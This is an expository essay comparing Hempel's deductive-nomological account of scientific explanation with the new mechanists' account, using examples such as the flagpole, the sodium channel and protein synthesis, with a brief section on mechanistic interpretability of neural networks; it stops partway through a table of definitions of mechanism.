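# Are mechanistic explanations deductions from laws or sequences of stages?

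## What is in dispute?

A scientific explanation answers a question about why something happens, such as why planets travel in ellipses or why a nerve cell passes on a signal. Philosophers of science disagree about what form the answer has to take. Carl Hempel, whose writings from the 1940s to the 1960s set the terms of the modern debate, held that to explain something is to deduce it from laws of nature together with particular facts. Around 2000, the "new mechanists", philosophers who mostly studied biology and neuroscience, replied that scientists in those fields explain a result by describing how parts produce it, stage by stage, and seldom derive it from laws. The disagreement now extends to computer science, where researchers who study the insides of artificial neural networks call their explanations mechanistic but disagree about what the word commits them to.

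An example from Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) can be read as either a sequence of stages or a deduction from laws. When a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, the mercury drops for a moment and then rises fast. Heat reaches the glass tube first, so the glass expands, the space inside it grows and the mercury sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does, and the column rises. Hempel and Oppenheim treat this two-stage account as an argument. The laws of thermal expansion for mercury and for glass, a statement that glass conducts heat poorly, and the facts about this thermometer together imply that the mercury will first drop and then rise. The dispute is over whether the account explains the mercury's movement because it describes the stages or because the movement follows from laws.

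### The vocabulary

The *explanandum* is whatever one wants to explain, and the *explanans* is the set of statements or descriptions that explain it. For example, if the explanandum is that a toilet cistern refills to the same level after every flush, the explanans describes how the float rises with the water and shuts the inlet valve. Hempel and Oppenheim reserved "explanandum" for the sentence that describes the phenomenon, which suits a theory of explanations as arguments, because only sentences can follow from other sentences. In *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), Hempel also used the word for the phenomenon itself, and this looser usage is acceptable here.

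*Deduction* is inference in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. For example, if every shop on a street closes on Sundays, the bakery is on that street, and today is Sunday, then the bakery must be closed.

A *law* is a true generalisation that does not hold by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with two of Hempel's examples. It is a law that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure, but if every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald, that is a coincidence. The law helps to explain why a particular sample of gas expanded when heated, whereas the fact about the board does not explain why any one member is bald. How exactly to distinguish laws from coincidences is an open problem, and Hempel found all the familiar proposals inadequate.

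A *ceteris paribus law* (the Latin means "other things being equal") is a generalisation that holds only while nothing interferes. For example, a thread breaks when it carries more weight than it can bear, unless a magnet is taking up the load. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), Canfield and Lehrer used this case in 1961 to argue that even the laws of physics need such a proviso before they can serve in Hempel's deductions. Biology, psychology and economics have hardly any exceptionless generalisations. Lack of vitamin C, for example, causes scurvy, but not in every situation.

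A *mechanism* consists of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. A *stage* is one step in its working, which brings about the next. In the cistern, the water lifts the float, the float tilts a lever, and the lever presses the valve shut. Arrangement alone does not make something a mechanism, since the parts of a jigsaw puzzle fit together but do nothing to one another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists the puzzle among the things that are not mechanisms.

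### Three questions that often run together

One dispute is over whether an explanation is an argument or a description. As the philosopher Wesley Salmon notes in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel held that every explanation is an argument, whether its premises guarantee the conclusion or only make it probable. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver 2000), the paper that did most to make the new mechanism known, holds that describing the mechanism for a phenomenon explains it. The two kinds of explanation are open to different criticisms, since an argument fails if its conclusion does not follow, while a description cannot be invalid but can be false or leave a gap between stages. It also helps to distinguish the mechanism from its description, because only the description might be a rival to an argument. Some philosophers call the causal structure itself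 the explanation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people who lose track of the difference often end in absurdity.

The dispute is over whether an explanation must cite laws. Hempel and Oppenheim consider it incomplete to say that a car overturned because one of its tyres blew out at high speed. This states no general law and gives too little detail about the circumstances for anyone to have predicted the accident. They are more lenient about the claim that a lump of sugar disappeared because somebody put it into hot tea, since one could probably supply the missing premises with a little effort. Machamer and colleagues think that the activities of the parts already account for the result, and that positing a law behind those activities adds nothing philosophically.

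How far apart these positions are depends on what counts as a law. If a science relies on generalisations that have exceptions, a philosopher can conclude that it explains nothing, which few people want to say about biology, conclude that explanation does not need laws, or widen the word "law" to include those generalisations. The entry on ceteris paribus laws says that the difference between the last two options may be partly terminological. So when one philosopher insists that every explanation needs laws and another denies it, the first may have in mind something like the rule about the thread while the second is thinking of Newton's laws.

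One dispute is whether an explanation must show that the explanandum was to be expected. For Hempel, this is the point of explaining. The laws and circumstances help us understand an event by showing that it had to happen, or very probably would. Improbable outcomes are a problem for this view. Suppose a drug cures fewer than half of the patients who take it, and Jones takes it and recovers. On Hempel's account of statistical explanation, the drug and its success rate cannot explain his recovery, because it was not to be expected. A mechanist might still trace how the drug acted in Jones's body, including the steps that could have gone the other way, and count that as an explanation.

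A person can answer these questions in almost any combination. If every member of the school board is bald and Jones is a member, it validly follows that Jones is bald. This argument shows that his baldness was to be expected, but it contains no law and explains nothing. A statistical law about a drug that rarely works gives us no reason to expect a patient to recover. A description of the cistern can lead a reader to fully expect the water to stop, although the person who gave it never constructed an argument.

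Hempel held that explanations are arguments, that they need laws, and that they show the outcome was to be expected. Most mechanists prefer descriptions to arguments and want to do without laws in Hempel's sense, but they disagree about whether explanations show that the outcome was to be expected. Machamer and colleagues define mechanisms as working in the same way always or for the most part, so anyone who knows such a mechanism can usually predict its result. A later definition, now widely adopted, drops this requirement to include mechanisms that work irregularly or only once.

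### Why the conflict needs an argument

The definitions allow an explanation to be both a deduction from laws and a sequence of stages, and the thermometer explanation seems to be both. Yet the mechanist Stuart Glennan has written that the new mechanists are "of one voice" in treating mechanistic explanation as an alternative to Hempel's. Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten quote that remark and disagree with it in *Mechanisms, laws and explanation*. They argue that many textbook mechanistic explanations are also *covering-law explanations*, a term for any explanation that uses laws and particular facts to show that the explanandum was to be expected.

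Their main example is Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. The explanation starts from a simple mechanism with two parts, a large mass M and a small mass m, a distance r apart, with the small one moving relative to the large one and nothing else near enough to matter. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between them as GMm/r², where G is a constant. Put that force into Newton's second law, which equates force with mass times acceleration, solve the resulting equation, and the elliptical orbit comes out. The description of the two bodies fills the place that Hempel reserved for particular facts, and Newton's laws fill the other. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that people overlook the mechanism in such cases because they start from the finished equation, in which the parts and their arrangement no longer show. (An orbit has parts and an interaction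 but hardly any stages. For stages proper the thermometer is the better case.)

Cartwright and colleagues claim that when an explanation is both mechanistic and a covering-law explanation, part of its force comes from the laws. They do not claim that every covering-law explanation is mechanistic, or that every good mechanistic explanation fits Hempel's pattern, and they deliberately leave open how strict the laws have to be.

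A mechanist can accept that the thermometer's behaviour could be deduced from laws. This view conflicts with Hempel's only if the mechanist also claims that a description of stages can explain even when no deduction is available, or that the deduction, when there is one, is not what explains the behaviour. Hempel's followers, in turn, must show that the account of the glass and the mercury explains only because laws underlie it, which takes more than producing a derivation alongside that account.

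### Single events and regularities

Saying that the cistern overflowed on Tuesday because a piece of grit had lodged in the valve explains a single event. The account of the float and the lever explains a regularity, that the water stops at the same level every time. Hempel and Oppenheim meant their model to cover both. They explain why an oar looks bent to someone in a rowing boat by the law of refraction and the facts about this oar and this water. They explain the law of refraction, which is itself a regularity, by deducing it from the more general wave theory of light.

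The arguments differ in the two cases. For single events, the defender of laws has to answer an objection. Michael Scriven, a critic of Hempel, pointed out that a man can explain an ink stain by saying that his knee hit the desk and caused the inkwell to tip over. The sentence mentions no law and is not an argument. Hempel replied that the word "caused" tacitly invokes a law, because whoever uses it claims that some regularity connects such knocks with such spills. Without that claim, the sentence would be only a report that the knee hit the desk and then the ink spilled. The reply is good if every causal claim implies a regularity, but that is a substantial view about causation, which an opponent can reject.

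Regularities are harder for the mechanist to explain. No list of what a cistern did in the past entails that it will stop filling at the same level tomorrow. Deducing a general conclusion requires a general premise, for instance that floats rise with the water. A mechanist who does not care about deduction still has to say why these stages will follow one another next time, and will have to appeal to how parts of this kind behave. The dispute is then about whether such a generalisation counts as a law.

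An argument about how regularities are explained does not settle how single events are explained, or vice versa. Cartwright and colleagues confine their thesis to regularities, so it does not cover Scriven's inkwell example, which concerns a single event. Nor does that example show that anyone can explain Kepler's law without Newton's. Mechanists also disagree about single events. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mechanisms, some of them speak of the mechanism that led to the First World War, although it ran only once, while others hold that a mechanism has to repeat.

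### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. For example, it might turn a passage of text, coded as numbers, into a probability for each word that could come next. In outline, the computation runs through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with other numbers, called *weights*, applies some fixed operations and passes on the results. Training on large amounts of data determines the weights. The numbers the network computes between a given input and its output are *activations*, and one complete run is a *forward pass*.

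Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a neural network is an odd object for a science to study, because researchers have all the weights and can compute the output for any input, yet typically do not know how the network performs the task. Interpretability research tries to find out. A *feature* is a property of the input that a pattern of activations represents, such as positive sentiment, although Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers also use the word for the pattern itself. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that researchers claim carries out a particular task. To test such a claim, they deliberately change one component, which is called an *intervention*, and see what changes downstream.

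All this is called mechanistic interpretability, but *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four meanings of "mechanistic", the broadest of which covers any interpretability research. The strictest requires researchers to find causal mechanisms between input and output. The paper describes a causal mechanism as a function governed by "lawlike regularities", which brings laws back into the definition. Williams and colleagues prefer the new mechanists' definition of a mechanism as organised causal interactions among parts.

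Researchers also disagree about what makes such an explanation good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want its steps to match the network's activations layer by layer, so correct outputs are not enough if the intermediate steps are wrong. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts for an explanation to match. They would judge a proposed division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does.

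## What does Hempel's model require of an explanation?

Hempel's deductive-nomological model ("nomological" comes from the Greek word for law) treats an explanation as an argument whose premises state particular facts and general laws. Hempel introduces it in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) with an observation the philosopher John Dewey made while washing dishes. Dewey took some glass tumblers out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew, stopped, then shrank back into the glasses. Dewey reasoned that he had trapped cool air in the tumblers. The hot glass warmed this air, which expanded and pushed the soap film outwards. As the glass cooled, the air contracted again.

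Written out in full, Hempel thinks, this explanation has the form:

```
C1, C2, ..., Ck     particular facts
L1, L2, ..., Lr     general laws
---------------
E                   the explanandum
```

The particular facts include that the tumblers were hotter than the surrounding air and stood in a puddle of soapy water, which formed a film around their rims. The laws include the gas laws and laws about how heat passes between bodies. E is the sentence stating that the bubbles grew and then receded.

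### The four conditions

Hempel and Oppenheim require that E, the description of what is being explained, follow logically from the premises, and that the premises include at least one law without which the derivation would fail. Without the law requirement, "the soap bubbles first expanded and then receded" would count as an explanation of why the bubbles first expanded, because it implies that they did, but nobody would accept it as the reason. The premises need not include particular facts. For example, astronomers can derive the motion of double stars (pairs of stars that orbit each other) from the laws of celestial mechanics alone.

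Third, the premises must have empirical content, meaning that an experiment or observation could in principle test them. This condition is technically redundant, because premises that entail an observable event already have a testable consequence. Hempel and Oppenheim list it separately because some supposed explanations in the natural and social sciences violate it.

Finally, the premises must be true, not just well supported by evidence. If good evidence were enough, an account could be a correct explanation for fifty years and stop being one when a better experiment undermined it. Hempel and Oppenheim think it more natural to say that such an account was never correct, although people once had good reason to believe it. They call an argument that meets every condition except perhaps truth a "potential" explanation. Hempel later gave the example of the phlogiston theory of combustion, which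 chemists discarded long ago.

These conditions set no minimum for how informative the law must be. Suppose a block of ice floats in a beaker of water, and the water level stays the same as the ice melts. By Archimedes' principle, the floating ice displaces its own weight of water. When it melts, it becomes exactly that weight of water, which fills the space its submerged part took up. The laws behind this explanation imply a much narrower law, that whenever ice floating in water melts at room temperature, the level does not change. Hempel accepts that this narrow law, together with the facts about the beaker, could also explain what happened. He thinks scientists should look for wider laws, but his model does not require them to. So if a child asks why the level stayed the same and is told that it always does when floating ice melts, the model counts that answer as an explanation.

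### Explanation and prediction

Hempel and Oppenheim also claim that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. We explain an event if we know it happened and then find laws and facts that entail it, and we predict it if we derive it from such laws and facts before it happens. An explanation is therefore fully adequate only if someone who had its premises in time could have used them to predict the event.

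The history of the barometer shows why Hempel's model is attractive. A suction pump cannot raise water more than about 34 feet. Torricelli suggested that the weight of the air presses on the water in the well and pushes it up the pipe until the column of water balances the air. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so if he was right, the air should support only about 2.4 feet of mercury. Hempel recounts that Torricelli confirmed this by experiment. A few years later, Pascal's brother-in-law carried a mercury barometer up a mountain, where there is less air overhead, and found that the column grew shorter as he climbed.

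In 1965 Hempel still held that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Scriven attacked the first claim. Syphilis is the only cause of paresis, a brain disease, so a doctor can explain a patient's paresis by his earlier syphilis. But few people with syphilis develop paresis, so the doctor would have been wrong to predict it. Hempel answered that, by this reasoning, we could explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes by saying that he had bought a ticket. This reply is partly fair, but the ticket does explain why he won rather than his brother, who never bought one.

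Scriven also described a bridge that collapses from metal fatigue. The investigators rule out an excessive load and external damage, and they find signs of fatigue, but they know only from the collapse that the fatigue was severe enough to bring the bridge down. Hempel calls such explanations "self-evidencing" and does not object to them. He claims only that someone who had known all the premises earlier could have predicted the collapse, and the example does not contradict this. He admits that the claim is almost trivial for deductive explanations, since their premises entail the event. The general principle behind it is more controversial, namely that any acceptable answer to a why-question must give us good grounds for believing that the event occurred.

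### Statistical laws and explanation sketches

Many laws give only probabilities. To cover them, Hempel added the *inductive-statistical model*. His example is John Jones, who has a severe streptococcal infection, takes penicillin and recovers. Write S for having the infection, P for receiving penicillin, R for recovering and j for Jones's case:

```
p(R, S and P) is close to 1
j is a case of S and P
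===========================  [makes practically certain]
j is a case of R
```

The double line means that the premises support the conclusion without entailing it, so Jones could still die even if they were all true. Hempel warns against writing the conclusion as "it is practically certain that Jones recovers", because Jones either recovers or does not, and his recovery is practically certain only relative to these premises. If we add that he had a strain of the bacterium that resists penicillin, his recovery may become unlikely. A valid deduction, by contrast, stays valid whatever premises one adds. Hempel therefore introduced a "requirement of maximal specificity", under which, roughly, an explanation has to take account of all the relevant facts known at the time.

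Not every statistical explanation is of this type. For example, we can explain deductively why a run of heads does not make tails more likely on the next toss. If a fair coin lands heads half the time and the tosses are independent, it follows that the probability of heads is still 1/2. This explains a statistical regularity, but not how any one toss lands.

Salmon objected to the demand for a high probability. He argued that if it is really a matter of chance whether something happens, we understand the rare outcome just as well as the common one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another possibility, that quantum mechanics explains the probability that an atom will decay but not why this particular atom decayed. Explanations in quantum mechanics would then be deductions after all, but individual chance events would have no explanation.

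Most everyday explanations mention neither a law nor a probability. For example, a farmer says that his haystack burned down because somebody dropped a lighted cigarette in it. Many dropped cigarettes go out harmlessly, so there is no law that they always cause fires. Hempel takes the farmer to mean that in circumstances like these, which the farmer cannot fully specify, a dropped cigarette is always followed by a fire. He compares such claims to a note that treasure is hidden somewhere, which becomes more useful the more closely it specifies the place. When most of the conditions and laws are missing, the claim is only a sketch of an explanation, which further research might fill in.

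Hempel and Oppenheim had already treated a newspaper story about the cotton market in this way. In the autumn of 1946, a large speculator in New Orleans who feared he held too much cotton began to sell. Smaller speculators panicked and sold too, and the price fell so sharply that three cotton exchanges suspended business. The story relies on the law of supply and demand and on regularities in how people protect their money. Nobody could state these precisely, so Hempel and Oppenheim call the explanation incomplete.

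The idea of a sketch is reasonable, but if every explanation without laws counts as a sketch of one with laws, no explanation can show that laws are unnecessary. Calling an explanation a sketch is therefore a convincing defence of the model only where we have independent reason to expect that someone could supply the missing laws. Hempel and Oppenheim do not always expect this. They say that when a critic explains peculiarities in an artist's work by a neurosis, the most we can usually take from the explanation is that the two tend to go together.

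### Arguments that meet the conditions but explain nothing

The earliest counterexample to the conditions came from Hempel and Oppenheim themselves. Suppose we want to explain why Mount Everest is snowcapped, using the law that all metals conduct heat. We choose this sentence as our particular fact: "If it is true that the Eiffel Tower conducts heat if it is metal, then Mount Everest is snowcapped." The sentence is true because Everest is snowcapped, and it entails that Everest is snowcapped only when combined with the law about metals. Any law can "explain" any fact in this way. Hempel and Oppenheim noticed that, once we accept the law, the only way to check the premise is to look at Everest. They therefore added a clause to their formal definition to exclude premises that we can verify only by verifying the explanandum.

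The better-known counterexamples need no logical tricks. A vertical flagpole 10 metres high stands on level ground, and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole, its shadow and the ray that just passes the top of the pole form a right-angled triangle, in which the tangent of 30 degrees (about 0.577) equals the height divided by the length of the shadow:

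shadow = 10 / 0.577 ≈ 17.3 m

This is a good explanation of why the shadow is 17.3 metres long. Now start with the shadow:

height = 17.3 × 0.577 ≈ 10 m

The second derivation is just as valid as the first, uses the same law, and has true and testable premises. Yet the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high. The explanation lies in the reasons of whoever put it up. The *asymmetry problem* is that we can often deduce in both directions when only one of the deductions is an explanation.

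Hempel considers a similar case and is not very worried by it. A simple pendulum of length l has a period, the time it takes to complete one full swing, of 2π√(l/g), where g is the acceleration of free fall. The period is about 2 seconds for a pendulum 100 centimetres long. We would say that the length explains the period and not the reverse, perhaps because we can control the period by changing the length. Hempel replies that we can also change the period at will, by changing the length, so he thinks that common sense gives no clear reason to prefer one direction of explanation.

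This reply does not work because Hempel assumes that the pendulum stays in one place. If we take it to the Moon, where gravity is weaker, a full swing takes almost 5 seconds although the length has not changed. So we can change the period without changing the length, whereas changing only the length also changes the period. Similarly, cutting two metres off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but when the sun moves and shortens the shadow, the pole stays the same height.

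A defender of the model could instead require that the facts in the premises come before the event. This would exclude the backward derivation, because light passes the pole slightly before the shadow forms. Hempel would not welcome the restriction, since he sees no good reason to rule out explanations that cite later events. It would also allow some deductions that do not explain. For example, a storm usually follows a sharp drop in a barometer's reading. If this were a strict law, we could deduce the storm from the earlier drop, but the drop would not explain the storm, because a fall in air pressure accounts for both.

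Hempel's reply to a similar medical example also applies to the barometer. Small white spots in the mouth, called Koplik spots, appear before the other symptoms of measles, but we would not say that a patient has a fever because he had the spots. Hempel suggests that we are reluctant because we doubt that the disease always follows the spots. Injecting a little of the virus into the cheek might produce the spots and nothing else. In that case there is no law, and the argument fails his conditions. Similarly, if we put a barometer in a chamber and pump out some of the air, the reading drops but no storm follows. However, we can amend the generalisation to say that a storm follows whenever the reading drops *and nobody has tampered with the instrument*. Even if that held without exception, the drop in the reading still would not explain the storm.

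The flagpole and barometer arguments get the direction of explanation wrong, while other arguments include something irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Salmon's: all males who regularly take birth-control pills fail to get pregnant, John Jones is a male who regularly takes them, and so he fails to get pregnant. The argument is sound, and its conclusion does not follow without the generalisation. Anyone who denies that the generalisation is a law has to say why, given that it follows from the fact that males do not get pregnant. A more promising reply is to add a rule against superfluous conditions. The generalisation remains true if we remove the condition about pills, so the rule would reject this argument and keep the simpler one that relies only on Jones being male.

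The new rule would not help with the flagpole, because we need the length of the shadow to calculate the height. The rule also shows how far the standards for explanations differ from those for arguments. As Salmon pointed out, an irrelevant premise ruins an explanation but does no harm to an argument.

### An explanation that does not meet the conditions

Scriven's ink stain example tests the opposite claim, that nothing is an explanation unless it meets Hempel's conditions. Hempel's main answer was that the word "caused" already implies a law. He also discusses Scriven's further argument that a cave-man could be as sure as a modern physicist that the ink spilled because somebody knocked the table, so discovering the laws of elasticity and inertia has not made this explanation more certain. If we asked the cave-man for a law, he could at best say that an unsteady ink bottle spills when someone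 knocks the table hard enough, which is not an exact law.

Hempel replies that it depends on what we want to explain. If we ask only why ink ran out of a full, open bottle that somebody had knocked over, elementary laws about fluids may be enough. If we ask why the stain has exactly this size and shape, no known laws will give us the answer, but neither will the fact that the bottle was knocked over. This seems right, and it shows that Scriven's example is less precise than it looks. Hempel adds that the cave-man may believe that every opaque liquid stains every cloth, which is false of mercury and of specially treated fabrics. This point is less persuasive, because the cave-man can be wrong about liquids in general and still be right about what happened to this carpet.

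Hempel uses an analogy to answer the objection that people identify causes without knowing any laws. An experienced carpenter can judge the area of a circle by eye without knowing the mathematical definition of its area, but the definition still applies to the circle. Similarly, a mechanic may know what is wrong with an engine even though he cannot state the laws that govern it.

The analogy makes it plausible that there are laws behind the mechanic's judgement, but the 1948 conditions require the explanans to *contain* laws, and the mechanic's explanation contains none. He cannot deduce the breakdown from a law he has never heard of. If Hempel is right about causation, a causal explanation is true only if some suitable law exists. This requirement is weaker than the 1948 one, and a person can satisfy it without giving an argument.

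### Deriving laws from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that they could not solve a problem about explaining regularities. We can deduce Kepler's laws of planetary motion from the conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. The deduction is valid and its premise is a true statement of law, but it only derives Kepler's laws from themselves. Deriving them from Newton's laws, by contrast, does explain them. To distinguish the two cases, Hempel and Oppenheim wanted a criterion for when one law is more comprehensive than another. They did not find one, so they restricted their formal definition of explanation to particular events.

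Forbidding the use of the explanandum as a premise does not solve the problem, because we can replace "K and B" with two premises, "B" and "if B, then K", which together are equivalent to it. K is then no longer a premise, but we can still deduce it. Requiring the premises to cover more phenomena than the conclusion does not help either, because "K and B" covers gases as well as planets.

The difficulty gets worse because the pointless derivation fully meets the requirement of strict deduction, while Newton's genuine explanation of Kepler's laws meets it only approximately. Hempel points out that Newton's theory, strictly speaking, contradicts Kepler's laws. The planets attract one another as well as being attracted by the Sun, so their orbits are not exact ellipses. Newton's theory entails only that Kepler's laws are very nearly true, and Hempel calls a derivation of this sort an "approximative"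 explanation.

Hempel says Newton's theory is better because it shows that the motions of falling bodies, planets, comets and tides all follow from a few basic laws, and it shows where the older laws go wrong and why nobody had noticed. Later philosophers, including Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, developed the idea that explanation consists in this kind of unification. But unification is not one of Hempel's four conditions.

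Hempel's model lacks a worked-out way to distinguish an explanation of a regularity from an elaborate restatement of it. This matters for the dispute with the mechanists because they mostly explain regularities, such as the fact that a nerve cell releases its chemical signal whenever it receives a certain input. A mechanist can say that an explanation differs from a restatement by describing the parts and what they do. Hempel's conditions do not require such a description, though it may be compatible with deduction, and Cartwright and colleagues think it often is.

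### What the counterexamples count against

The examples of the flagpole, the barometer and the birth-control pills refute the claim that deduction from laws is enough for an explanation. They do not show that explanations can do without deduction or laws, because in each case there is a better explanation which may well fit Hempel's schema: the height of the pole explains the shadow, the fall in air pressure explains the storm, and Jones's sex explains why he is not pregnant. Deduction from laws is not enough to explain regularities either, since Kepler's laws can be deduced from their conjunction with Boyle's law, but that conjunction does not explain them.

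Only the ink stain example bears on whether an explanation must include deduction and laws. It gives good reason to think that a person can explain a single event without producing an argument, but it doesn't settle whether an unstated law is still required.

Hempel and Oppenheim added a logical condition to the model after the Everest example. The flagpole example suggests that adding another will not be enough, since both derivations use the same law and the same triangle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, Hempel's account is concerned only with logical form and leaves out any physical connection between the explanandum and the facts that explain it. In the flagpole example, the missing connection is that the pole produces the shadow by blocking the light, while the shadow has no effect on the pole.

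In this case, the deduction still contributes something once we add this causal fact. The fact that the pole blocks the light explains why there is a shadow, but we need the calculation to see why the shadow is 17.3 metres long and not 12.

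## What do the mechanists put in its place?

A flagpole produces its shadow by blocking the light, and the new mechanists call blocking an *activity*. Machamer and colleagues base their account of explanation on activities and the things that engage in them, which they call *entities*. They define mechanisms as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from "start or set-up" to "finish or termination" conditions. They developed the account for molecular biology and neurobiology, and do not claim that every scientific explanation describes a mechanism.

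Machamer and colleagues think that a mechanism needs both entities and activities. Penicillin cures pneumonia through something it does, not just by being present. Activities in turn depend on the properties of entities. For example, a signalling molecule can bind to a receptor on a nerve cell only because the two have suitable shapes and charges. The entities must also be in the right places, and the activities must happen in the right order, at the right speed and for long enough.

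On this view, "cause" is an abstract word that stands in for a more specific verb, such as push, carry or burn. Hempel took "caused" in Scriven's ink stain example to imply a law, but Machamer and colleagues take it to stand for an activity, knocking something over.

### From set-up to termination

A description of a mechanism begins with its *set-up conditions*: the entities, their relevant properties and arrangement, and background conditions such as temperature and available energy. Earlier processes may have brought these about, but scientists treat them as a snapshot. *Intermediate activities* then lead to the *termination conditions*, a state that scientists single out as the end point, such as a finished product or an equilibrium. Machamer and colleagues avoid the words "input" and "output" because most of the set-up, such as the shape of a protein, is part of the mechanism rather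 than something fed into it.

They represent a simple mechanism as

A → B → C

The letters stand for stages, and the arrows for the activities by which each stage brings about the next. *Productive continuity* means that no arrow is missing. If nobody can say what activity leads from B to C, the description has an explanatory gap, even if B and C are both real and C always follows B.

The biochemist Paul Zamecnik left such a gap in his 1953 diagram of how cells make proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids in a particular order. The diagram showed where the energy came from, how the cell activated the amino acids, and where it joined them. It did not include any activity that could put the amino acids in the right order.

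### The sodium channel

The most detailed example in *Thinking about Mechanisms* is the depolarisation of a nerve cell. At rest, the fluid inside the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the fluid outside. Depolarisation is a change in the positive direction. It happens when channels in the cell's membrane open and let in sodium ions, which carry a positive charge and are more concentrated outside the cell.

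Each channel is a protein with a corkscrew-shaped section, or helix, that has positive charges spaced evenly along it and serves as the "voltage gate". A hairpin bend in the protein, which has its own pattern of charges, will line the pore.

| What happens | Place in the mechanism | Kind of activity |
|---|---|---|
| The membrane is near −70 mV and the channel is closed. A wave of depolarisation is spreading towards it along the nerve fibre. | Set-up | |
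| The arriving depolarisation repels the positive charges in the helix. | Intermediate | Electro-chemical |
| The helix turns on its axis and opens a pore. | Intermediate | Geometrico-mechanical |
| The protein bends and moves the hairpin into the pore, where its charges make the channel selective for sodium. | Intermediate | Geometrico-mechanical |
| Sodium ions move into the cell by diffusion and electrical attraction. | Intermediate | Energetic and electro-chemical |
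| The cell contains more sodium and has depolarised, with the voltage peaking at about +50 mV. | Termination | |

Machamer and colleagues take their description of the protein's movements from a 1992 textbook, so the example illustrates the form of a mechanistic explanation better than it reflects current knowledge of the channel.

Someone could connect the first row to the last with the generalisation that when a wave of depolarisation reaches this part of a nerve cell, sodium enters and the voltage rises. Machamer and colleagues would say that this is the regularity we want to explain, and that the repelling, turning and bending in the middle rows explain it. Those rows also show what could go wrong. The generalisation holds only under suitable conditions, including the right temperature and acidity and the absence of certain drugs. Machamer and colleagues include these conditions in the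 set-up, so their description gives some content to the phrase "other things being equal".

### Where the description stops

We could ask how any of these steps works. The opening of the channel is part of depolarisation, which is part of the mechanism by which one nerve cell signals to another. We could also go further down and ask why like charges repel. Descriptions of mechanisms *bottom out* when they reach entities and activities that a field accepts as unproblematic. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and ions, and at the kinds of activity listed in the table, along with electro-magnetic ones such as the conduction of electrical impulses. They rarely go down to quantum mechanics to explain a chemical bond. A neurobiologist who studies animal behaviour may stop at a much higher level.

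Whether a description has a gap therefore depends partly on the reader. Machamer and colleagues accept this. They say there is "no logical story" about why some activities count as basic, and suggest that we find pushing and turning intelligible because we see and feel them.

A description of a mechanism can develop a gap when a field starts to question one of the mechanism's basic activities. Hempel's explanations also leave something unexplained, since deriving Kepler's laws from Newton's does not explain Newton's laws. But whether Kepler's laws follow from Newton's, even approximately, does not depend on what physicists find unproblematic.

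### Schemas and sketches

Scientists usually want to describe a type of mechanism and not every detail of one instance. A *mechanism schema* is an abstract description that someone can fill in with known parts and activities. A familiar schema in molecular biology is

DNA → RNA → protein

The schema DNA → RNA → protein applies to most protein synthesis in most species. In some viruses the schema is RNA → protein, and in retroviruses it is RNA → DNA → RNA → protein. These are as abstract as the first schema but apply to far fewer cases. Filling in a schema can yield a prediction. For example, a biologist who knows the order of the bases (the chemical units of DNA) in the coding part of a gene can work out the order of the amino acids in the protein.

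A *mechanism sketch* is a description with gaps, or black boxes, that nobody yet knows how to fill. Zamecnik's diagram was a sketch. In 1954 the molecular biologist James Watson proposed an activity to fill the gap. He suggested that RNA has a row of differently shaped holes, that each amino acid falls into the hole that fits it, and that neighbouring amino acids then bond to form the protein.

This proposal was plausible but wrong. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, the particles where the cell makes proteins. Biologists found that this RNA had its bases in much the same order even in species whose DNA differed greatly. Such similar RNA was unlikely to have holes different enough to produce different proteins. Later work showed that messenger RNA carries the order of bases from the DNA. Small molecules called transfer RNAs bring the amino acids, and hydrogen bonds between matching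 bases line them up.

So a description can be free of gaps and still be false. Machamer and colleagues say the proposed holes made protein synthesis intelligible by showing how it might happen, even though it does not happen that way. Such a description resembles what Hempel called a potential explanation.

Hempel also used the word "sketch", but for an explanation that left out laws and conditions. To complete the farmer's explanation of his burnt haystack, Hempel would look for them, whereas a mechanist would want to know how the cigarette heated the straw and how the fire spread.

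### Three definitions of mechanism

In 1996, before Machamer and colleagues, Glennan defined the mechanism underlying a behaviour as a complex system that produces the behaviour through the interaction of its parts "according to direct causal laws". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that his definition of the term was the first. He also thought that each causal law has a mechanism behind it, and that the laws of that mechanism have another behind them, until we reach the fundamental laws of physics, which have none.

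In 2002 Glennan replaced the laws with "direct, invariant, change-relating generalizations". A generalisation is change-relating if it states how a change in one part brings about a change in another. It is invariant, roughly, if it still holds when somebody intervenes to make the first change. For example, the valve in a toilet cistern closes further as the float rises, even if you lift the float by hand. The generalisation need not hold for every cistern, or for this one after somebody bends the lever.

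In *Explanation* (2005), Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function in virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. They prefer "operation" to "activity" because it draws attention to the part acted on as well as the part that acts. An enzyme, for example, operates on another molecule and changes it.

| | Laws | Regularity | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
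| Glennan (1996) | Govern how the parts interact | Comes from the laws | Not required |
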